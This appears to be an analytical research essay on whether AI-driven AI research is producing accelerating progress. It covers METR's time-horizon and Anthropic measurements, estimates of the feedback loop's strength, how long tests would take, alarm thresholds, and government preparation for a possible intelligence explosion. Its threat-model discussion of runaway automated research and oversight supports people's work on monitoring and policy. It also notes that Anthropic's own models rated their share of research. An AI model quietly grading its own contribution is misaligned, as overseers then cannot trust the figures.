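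METR calculates its time horizon from tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have completed under timed conditions. It fits a curve to show how the success rate of AI systems falls as the tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. Progress on this measure is steady if the horizon's doubling time stays constant, and accelerating if each doubling takes less time than the last.

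The doubling time depends a lot on where the calculation starts. In METR's figures from January 2026, it was 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These correspond to growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. The shorter doubling times in later periods suggest acceleration, but the three periods overlap, and the shortest contains the fewest models, so one strong model near its end can change the result considerably. METR also corrected its method in March, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

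The tasks are also too short to measure recent models well. Ord notes that the longest ones take people about 16 hours and that METR advises against using them to estimate longer horizons. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, which on this measure is a constant pace.

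An industry's total revenue can also grow faster each year when no single company's growth is speeding up. Todd (2026) shows this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* with the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. This kind of acceleration ends when the faster-growing company makes up nearly all of the total, unless that company's own growth speeds up.

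### Why the scale matters

Whether progress accelerates can depend on the units used to measure it. Ord's example is the Elo rating used in chess, which is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, so their progress looks linear. But each fixed gain in Elo multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds.

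Some measures of AI progress can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Suppose an AI system completes 90% of its tasks correctly one year, 95% the next and 100% the year after. Its success rate rises by five points each year, but its average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 20 and then to infinity.

Ord points out that METR's horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks per failure. If the horizon became infinite, AI systems would be perfectly reliable at tasks of any length of the kinds in the test. They could still be worse than people at learning from little data or having original ideas, and a later system could do the same work with far less computing. A horizon that curves sharply upwards may therefore mean only that AI systems are close to mastering a narrow set of tasks.

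The same percentage increase in the time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability, depending on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizon from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

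The horizon's doubling time has shortened since 2024, as the leading models moved beyond half an hour. If ability had improved at a constant rate, the horizon's growth should have slowed once models had passed through the easy range. Fithian's correction therefore gives no reason to dismiss the acceleration, and may make it larger.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that AI capability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature, because every test measures something related to capability but different from it. Without such a scale, one cannot say that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall.

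The growth equation requires only a scale on which equal steps correspond to equal multiplications of the software level, whether or not they correspond to equal amounts of intelligence. The Epoch index comes fairly close to this. Cunningham and colleagues note that scores have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, over many orders of magnitude. If better software acts like more compute, each point represents about the same percentage gain in the software level. A steeper rise in the index over time then means that the software level is growing at a faster percentage rate, at least while the relationship with compute holds.

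### The doubled pace at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training and computing, and it interviewed staff. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing other evidence, METR estimated that overall progress had sped up about twofold. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the baseline period as March 2024 to October 2025 and METR's wider range as 1.3 to 3.

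METR was confident that the computing used for training had not begun to grow faster, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If the total acceleration is 1.9-fold, AI's share is about 1.7-fold. In a September 2026 system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model), Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The 1.7-fold estimate is easier to reconcile with that report than the 1.9-fold total is, though METR's range still allows a larger contribution from AI.

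Software progress has probably sped up more than the index has. The index also rises when companies train with more computing, but METR found no faster growth there, so software would have to supply the whole increase. If software and computing each account for half of the usual gains, as Forethought assumes, a 1.9-fold acceleration of the index requires software to improve 2.8 times as fast as before. METR's confidence interval translates to between 2 and 4.6 times.

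The measurement compares the average pace of two periods, so it cannot show by itself whether the pace is still rising. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump in ability when the company introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old pace. The unreleased models do not fit that explanation, because they continue the faster trend. According to the same post, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5-fold in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. It estimated 1.7-fold in the card for Haiku 5.5, and METR obtained 1.9-fold by adding more unreleased models. Continuing acceleration would produce rising estimates like these, but all three lie within METR's confidence interval.

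The unreleased models may also explain why the public index shows no similar change, since they cannot affect it until they are released. Another possibility is that Anthropic gained ground on its competitors. The public index follows the best model from any company, so a company that starts from behind can improve faster than the index for a while.

METR gave two reasons why the acceleration might be smaller than measured. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI systems may have improved more on these than on other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The Epoch series gives some evidence against the second reason, because almost all of the baseline period falls after April 2024, when the industry's best score was already rising faster than before.

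Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a response from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help competitors go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

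METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident about this, since its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

### How much research AI systems do

Anthropic also measures the share of its research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under only high-level human supervision. That share rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the company's AI systems helped to assess their own contribution.

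The share of research work done by AI does not measure the pace of progress. Staff may first delegate easy work that contributes little to better models, and the share cannot exceed 100% however fast research becomes. METR's interviews with staff also suggested that research at Anthropic advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

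The speed of the increase still matters for warning time. If r under full automation is 1.4, the loop is near-critical while AI contributes 64% to 79% of the research effort. If Anthropic's measure tracked that effort and kept rising by about four percentage points a month, the loop would pass through this range in under four months. But the measure may not track research effort, because assisted work also adds to that effort, and the rise may slow if the remaining tasks are harder to automate.

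Code output has risen faster than the overall pace of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the amount of code each of its engineers adds to the company's software per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from such figures how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become, and noted that colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

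The inference depends on how much other work each piece of code requires. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on code, and each new piece still needs as much planning and discussion as before. Even if writing code took no time, they could produce only twice as much. An eightfold increase therefore means that they also do the other work much faster, that it was a small part of the job, or that they now write code that needs less of it. In the last case, much of the additional code may be worth little. One reader of Kwa's analysis said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

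In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. The 12-fold figure is still consistent with a twofold acceleration, because with Forethought's median value of 0.3 for λ, multiplying research labour by 12 makes software progress only 2.1 times as fast.

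Data from other companies are less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI at work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI systems at OpenAI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the scenario *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's time horizon had predicted. Naam had already argued in September that AI capability had reached a higher level but that its growth rate had not kept rising.

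Real research tasks are more relevant to the feedback loop than most benchmarks, which tend to use clear problems with checkable answers. But Naam compares OpenAI's figures with very steep forecasts, so his evidence counts against an acceleration that fast but does not rule out the slower one that METR measured. His evidence also covers only four months and includes hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

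METR's November update found a similar gap between tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgement. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for work such as choosing a new research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

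If AI research needs both coding and judgement, judgement will limit the feedback loop as coding becomes easier, though this limit may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of how AI systems and human researchers decide what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

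METR researchers tested autonomous research on a well-defined problem by giving AI agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains had almost stopped once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors could keep making progress at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that running more agents currently adds little to the feedback. The agents' results come from a single run on one small model, so they are weak evidence about research on the largest models.

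### An estimate of the loop's current strength

Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of 0.6 for the effective r, here called the loop strength, is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{loop strength}=\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times u\times 6.5$$

The ratio of g_A to g_R is the return to research estimated from past growth, where g_R covers all inputs, including computing. The quantity u is how many log points research productivity rises when AI systems improve by one point on the Epoch index. The last number is how many points the index rises when the software level grows by one log point, or about 2.7-fold.

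They set the return to research at 1 because estimates suggested that both software efficiency and research inputs were roughly tripling every year. They took the 6.5 from the relationship between index scores and training computing, assuming that better software has the same effect as more computing. At the threshold, u is therefore 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make research at Anthropic about 15% more productive.

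No study measures u directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from reported productivity gains. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spreading that fourfold gain evenly over the 16 points gives about 9% per point and a loop strength of about 0.56.

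Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) considered the company's staff survey weak evidence because of its sample size, the wording and detail of its questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions in general. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. Over the same 16 points, gains of that size would work out to 2% to 4% per point.

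Even if the fourfold gain for engineers is accurate, it would not quadruple research effort, because research also requires computing. Salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If labour also has a weight of a third in research, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies research effort by only about 1.6. The gain per point then falls to 3%, and the loop strength to about 0.2.

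Other problems could make the estimate too low. The 9% is an average over all 16 points, but AI may have helped little at first and much more later. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, the recent gain per point was about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

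The October polls give a rough idea of the recent trend. At the threshold, research productivity has to double with every 4.5-point gain on the index, which would take less than four months at the industry's recent pace. Anthropic's staff reported that their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the company's newest internal model. The reports would imply that the loop is above the threshold if the two models are less than 4.5 points apart, and at half the required strength if they are nine points apart. This calculation assumes the reports are accurate and again treats staff productivity as total research effort.

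The threshold also depends on the growth rate of software efficiency, which determines the return to research. The next table recalculates the threshold for several published growth rates. The middle column keeps the value of 6.5. The right-hand column instead uses the value at which the assumed software growth and 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute together produce the index's actual rise of about 14.5 points a year.

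| Annual growth in software efficiency | Threshold with the published value of 6.5 | Threshold matched to the index's actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 42% | 36% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 20% |
| 3-fold | 15% | 18% |
| 10-fold | 7% | 13% |

With tenfold growth and the published value, the threshold falls below 9%, so the loop would already sustain its own acceleration. But software cannot grow that fast and still add 6.5 points for every log point, because the index would then rise by about 25 points a year. After the correction, 9% is below the threshold in every row. The conclusion that the loop was below the threshold on average over this period therefore holds for a wide range of growth rates, but it would not hold if u had recently risen sharply.

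The value of 6.5 could also be wrong if computing stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing until companies had larger computers, and the loop would stall without new chips. But researchers may have found such algorithms mainly because computing kept growing. With fixed computing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well on a small scale.

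In their METR research note, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Plausible inputs yield values from about 0.2 to slightly above 1. Most are well below the near-critical range, and those near or above 1 depend on recent gains being much larger than the average.

### Explanations for a doubled pace

A near-critical loop could not have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic by itself, because with fixed computing power and β = 1, feedback at r = 1.05 takes more than five years to double today's pace. Either AI took over research tasks quickly or outside inputs kept growing, and probably both.

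The second explanation remains possible even though METR found that training compute did not grow faster. As shown earlier, steady growth in compute can speed up progress even below the threshold, once more compute also means more automated research. Larger training runs also make AI systems better at research. An acceleration can therefore be 80% "due to AI" and still depend on a continuing supply of chips.

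We can learn little from a single doubling, as the next example shows. Suppose outside inputs keep tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and the software level also triples every year at first. Without feedback, the pace would stay constant. Then AI systems start to add research effort. In one loop, the effective r is 0.7 and β is 1. In the other, the effective r is 1.1 and β is 0.5, so the feedback is stronger but extra effort raises the pace less. The example leaves out the effect of larger training runs on AI ability, which would speed up both loops.

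| | Weak loop (r = 0.7, β = 1) | Near-critical loop (r = 1.1, β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pace after one year | 1.9 times the start | 1.9 times the start |
| Pace after two years | 2.6 times | 3.8 times |
| Pace after three years | 3.1 times | 9 times |
| Later course if inputs keep growing | Levels off at 3.3 times | Equation breaks down after 4.4 years |

After one year, the two loops have almost the same pace. By the third year, one has nearly stopped accelerating, while the other is progressing almost three times as fast and is about sixteen months from the point where the equation breaks down.

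METR's measurement at Anthropic fits the weak and near-critical loops equally well, as do the shorter doubling times of the time horizon since 2024 and the growing share of research that Claude leads. The steady public index, Naam's figures from OpenAI and the early plateau in the NanoGPT experiment fit the weak loop better. They could fit a near-critical loop only if it had become strong very recently, or mainly inside Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues' average of 9% also favours the weak loop.

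The most likely explanation is therefore that the feedback loop is below the threshold but getting stronger, while its inputs keep growing. The evidence for how strong the loop is now is much weaker than the evidence that it is strengthening, because most public productivity data cover older models and Anthropic has published the least about the newest ones.

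## How long it takes to tell acceleration from ordinary progress

In the last example, a weak loop and a near-critical one had the same pace after a year because outside inputs drove most of the rise. Telling acceleration from ordinary progress is easiest if those inputs stay fixed. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing, β = 1, and the software level doubles every 4.5 months at first. An observer has to decide whether r is 0.95, in which case progress slows, or 1.05, in which case it accelerates by itself.

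### Two loops on either side of the threshold

The growth equation gives both paths. The figures in this table, and the others below that name no source, are illustrative calculations.

| Time | Pace at r = 0.95 | Pace at r = 1.05 | Gap between the two software levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4% below the start | 5% above | 4% |
| 1 year | 8% below | 10% above | 19% |
| 2 years | 16% below | 23% above | Twofold |
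| 3 years | 22% below | 38% above | Fivefold |

A twofold gap is hard to see when software improves a lot in both cases. After two years, the observer has to tell a 30-fold improvement from a 60-fold one. Tadepalli's range for yearly efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02 log points, allows anything from a 2.3-fold to a 57-fold improvement over the same period.

Using one consistent measure removes part of this problem, because an error that stays the same every year does not look like acceleration. But the observer still has to estimate the starting pace from the same record, and a slightly higher starting pace explains most of the gap between the two curves. After adjusting for this, the curves differ by at most about 2% after one year and 9% after two.

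Noise matters most near the threshold because feedback adds so little to growth there. At r = 1.05, feedback adds 0.09 log points to the first year's growth of about 1.9. A single discovery that makes software 10% more efficient adds just as much. Giving the automated researchers 10% more chips immediately raises the pace by about 10%, an increase that feedback takes a full year to produce. A new training method equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute, as some have been in particular areas, adds 1.6 log points. At r = 1.4, feedback adds 1.5 log points in the first year, so the effect of a 10% discovery is small by comparison.

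Observers could instead follow one improvement and see whether its effect grows. Burtsev derives how fast the effect changes near the threshold when improvements take time to feed back into research. If the delay is six months, a discovery that puts software 10% ahead of where it would have been leaves it about 10.5% ahead a year later at r = 1.05, and about 9.5% ahead at r = 0.95. To tell these cases apart, observers would need to know where software would have been without the discovery far more precisely than anyone does.

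### How long a reliable test takes

With more data, an observer can eventually tell acceleration from ordinary progress, and standard statistical theory shows roughly how long this takes. Suppose discoveries arrive irregularly, so each year's growth differs from the model's path by a random amount. Suppose also that the observer measures the software level perfectly, picks whichever value of r fits better, and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction.

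| Typical yearly surprise | Length of test if the starting pace is known | Length of test if observers must estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 log points | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.2 log points | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.4 log points | 3.4 years | 4.9 years |

A surprise of 0.2 means that growth in a typical year is about 11% away from its expected value, which is modest for a young field. When observers have to estimate the starting pace, the length of the test is approximately

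$$T\approx\left(\frac{11.4\,s}{\Delta r\,g_0^2}\right)^{2/3}$$

Here s is the typical yearly surprise, Δr is the gap between the two values of r, and g₀ is the starting pace in log points a year. Halving the gap makes the test take about 60% longer. With s = 0.2, telling r = 0.99 from r = 1.01 would take about ten years.

Measuring more often does not help much in this model. A surprise changes the software level permanently, so frequent measurements only record the same surprise in more detail. They do reduce the effect of measurement error, which the table leaves out.

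These tests are slow, but near the threshold there is time to run them. At r = 1.05 the pace takes 9.7 years to rise tenfold, so a test that lasts 3.3 years ends more than six years before that point. Stronger feedback can be recognised sooner but leaves far less time afterwards. With the same yearly surprise, observers could tell r = 1.4 from r = 1.05 after about ten months, only five months before the pace had risen tenfold. An eightfold initial speed-up divides all these times by eight, provided that surprises also arrive eight times as often. The test at r = 1.05 would then take five months and end less than ten months before the tenfold rise.

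Assuming fixed computing shortens the test more than any of the other assumptions. If computing for automated researchers grows by about 21% a year and nobody outside the company knows it, a loop at r = 0.95 initially speeds up exactly as much as a loop at r = 1.05 with fixed computing. Their paces are still within 9% of each other after three years. The weaker loop eventually levels off at twice its starting pace, but observers would need many years of data to see that from the curve alone. The stock of AI chips has recently more than tripled each year, so 21% would be a small error in an outsider's estimate.

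### Choosing an alarm level

Governments and companies may have to act before any such test is complete. They could agree to respond when the pace reaches some multiple, M, of its starting value. Under the growth equation, 1/M of the original time to breakdown would then remain, so an alarm set at five times the starting pace would leave a fifth of that time.

The equation will probably fail before that point, so the next table gives only the time until the pace has increased tenfold, with computing power held fixed and no initial speed-up.

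| Alarm level | Time left at r = 1.4 | Time left at r = 1.1 | Time left at r = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the starting pace | 11 months | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 3.1 years | 6.1 years |
| Twice | 6.5 months | 2.2 years | 4.3 years |
| Three times | 4 months | 1.3 years | 2.5 years |

Even these warning times are too long if observers calculate the pace from growth over the past year, because that average lags behind the current pace. At r = 1.05, the yearly average doubles about six months after the actual pace does, which still leaves 3.8 years of warning. At r = 1.4, it leaves less than two months. Measuring growth over three months reduces the lag but doubles the effect of random surprises on the estimated pace.

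A low alarm level gives more warning time but also more false alarms. If the typical yearly surprise is 0.2 log points, an alarm set at 10% above the starting pace would go off in about 18% of years even when the pace is steady. Raising the level to 25% cuts this to about 1%. If the typical surprise is 0.4 log points, the 25% alarm goes off falsely about one year in eight, and the level must rise to 50% to bring the rate back to 1%.

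Raising the alarm level helps less against false alarms that have a systematic cause. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year, the acceleration that new chips cause at r = 0.9 would set off a twofold alarm but not a fivefold one. At r = 0.95 it would set off both. The extra certainty also shortens the warning. At r = 1.1 with the same growth in computing, a twofold alarm leaves ten and a half months before the pace reaches tenfold, while a fivefold alarm leaves less than four.

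Whether such an alarm counts as false depends on its purpose. A government needs to distinguish r = 0.9 from r = 1.1 to know whether limiting chips would end the acceleration. It doesn't need to if it only wants to know whether its safety rules can keep up, because a doubled pace is a problem whatever caused it.

Missed alarms are harder to notice. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the loop rises slightly above the threshold and falls back below it well before AI becomes broadly competent, with no obvious takeoff. Without feedback, broadly competent AI arrives after 24 years and a far more capable system 72 years after that. With this brief, weak feedback, the two intervals shrink to about 13 and 12 years. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, not as forecasts, but the example shows why an alarm triggered only by a dramatic rise could miss an important change.

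A public alarm could also miss progress inside companies. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use their research systems internally first, so AI could take over much of the research before outsiders see it.

So far, companies have published measurements without saying what they would do at any particular value. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported figures on staff productivity, AI's role in development and its own ability to oversee AI agents, but has not proposed thresholds at which these figures would trigger limits.

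Enforcing a threshold on r would require more precise measurements than anyone has. Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to prevent an intelligence explosion could cap efficiency progress so that each doubling of cumulative research effort yields at most one doubling of efficiency. At his central estimate, this would mean lowering efficiency returns by about 6%. A regulator would have to enforce that small reduction even though the top of his range for yearly efficiency growth is almost five times the bottom.

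### Measurements that would separate the causes

A curve of past progress combines the effects of feedback, chips, staff and luck. Several authors have proposed measurements that would help separate these effects.

| Measurement | What it would help to tell apart | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to reach a fixed test score | Better software and larger training runs | Whether people or AI systems found the improvements |
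| Computing, staff and money assigned to research | Feedback and growth in outside inputs | How much each input contributes |
| Share of technical advances produced by AI | AI's contribution and people's | How important each advance is |
| Generation time | Shorter cycles and larger gains per cycle | Which side of the threshold the loop is on |
| Experiments with assigned computing budgets | Limits from computing and limits from labour | Whether the results hold for the largest models |
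| Share of AI's contributions that reach the next system | Useful research and work that fails review | How hard the next improvements will be |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes the broadest set of metrics, 14 in all, and stresses that no single one is enough. Its most direct measure of software progress is the yearly reduction in the computing needed to reach a given test score. The paper recommends that companies report this reduction for both training and running AI systems. The figure for running them matters most to the feedback loop.

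The paper also proposes tracking how companies divide their computing among research activities. This would have a large effect on the two-loop test above, because it would reveal the hidden 21% growth that makes r = 0.95 look like r = 1.05. Another proposed metric is computing's share of research spending, which may rise as AI systems replace staff. This metric is more ambiguous, because the share also rises when a company runs larger experiments with the same staff. Because some of these figures are commercially sensitive, the paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

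Cunningham and colleagues identify three large gaps in the data needed to calculate the loop's strength: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and how much AI contributes to research. With these figures, observers could calculate the loop's strength directly instead of waiting for the curve to bend. The calculation would need to be accurate to within about 5% to distinguish a strength of 0.95 from one of 1.05, but much rougher data could rule out 0.5 or 1.5.

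AI's contribution is the hardest of these to measure. One of the 14 metrics comes from experiments in which people, AI systems, and people working with AI attempt the same research tasks. This would be better evidence than staff guesses about their own productivity, but the human participants differ from one experiment to the next, which makes it hard to measure the trend observers need. Anthropic has a more detailed record of its own work. Tadepalli reports that the company sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each one, but published only the totals. Publishing the ratings would show whether AI was taking over the difficult categories or only completing the automation of the easy ones.

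Reports of generation times, which Ord suggested governments could require, would help observers rule out explanations. Suppose the pace doubles in two years, over four generations of six months each. Since feedback can raise the pace at most r-fold per generation, feedback alone could explain the doubling only if r were at least 1.19. In a near-critical loop, where r is close to 1, more computing, wider automation or some other change must also have contributed.

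Controlled experiments could separate the effects of staff and computing, which company records cannot do because the two grew together. Ho and Whitfill have proposed randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how many useful innovations they find. They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If the algorithms do, a shortage of computing is less likely to stop the loop. But a convincing test needs enough computing to train a model at the largest scale, which few organisations outside the leading companies have.

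Burtsev would measure the fraction of AI's potential contribution that survives evaluation, integration and training to improve the next system, which most of the other proposals leave out. If human review or experiments become a bottleneck, this fraction can fall as AI systems produce more research. An AI system could then become much better at research without strengthening the loop much. Burtsev would also measure how improvements spread between organisations. In his model, every company can be below the threshold by itself while the whole industry is above it, because each company's advances make the others more productive. Detecting this would require data from more than one developer.

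If regulators could require only a few of these measurements, they should prioritize the growth of software efficiency and of computing used for research. Both measurements are directly relevant to the two-loop test, and companies could produce them largely from records they already keep. Experiments are slower, but they are the best way to find out whether past returns would continue if computing were held fixed.

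### What an unclear warning is worth

The case for a long warning, even an ambiguous one, is that it gives people time to learn. Ord comes close to this view when he warns about large jumps between systems. Slower acceleration leaves more intermediate systems to learn from. If new systems appear every six months, then while the pace rises from twice to ten times its starting value, people would see about nine generations at r = 1.05 and one at r = 1.4.

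Time alone does not guarantee good decisions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues write that it already takes years to understand a new technology and develop responses to it. They worry that rapid progress could push decision-makers into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce, but they also think it could draw attention to the problem and lead to reforms.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, take the opposing view in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They argue that governments must prepare before the evidence is clear and activate their plans as it emerges. Legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. The preparations they suggest include emergency plans, tools for verifying international agreements, and procedures that would let data centres pause particular research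 workloads.

Their main reason is that progress could outpace normal policymaking, which applies most strongly well above the threshold. A different problem arises when each new measurement is consistent with both a fading loop and an accelerating one, because anyone who opposes a costly response can reasonably ask to wait for the next measurement. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely, so even people who agree on the data might disagree about whether one had begun.

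Whether it is safe to wait for a clear signal depends on r, which is what observers are trying to measure. Suppose a response takes two years to prepare and must be in place before the pace rises tenfold. At r = 1.05 with fixed computing, a government could spend more than three years on the test and still finish preparing years early. At r = 1.4, the tenfold rise takes about 15 months, so a government that had not started preparing before full automation would be too late. Waiting therefore works only if returns are close to the threshold, and most estimates of r put much more probability above 1.1 than between 1 and 1.1.

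This is a reason to prepare early, but not to impose every restriction early. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse powers over AI research, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one, and that delaying progress also delays its benefits. Most of these harms arise when a government uses its powers, but much of the delay in responding comes from creating them. A government could therefore write the rules and build the means of enforcement now, require detailed reporting at a low alarm level, and reserve limits on research for a higher one. A false alarm at the low level would lead to little more than extra paperwork.
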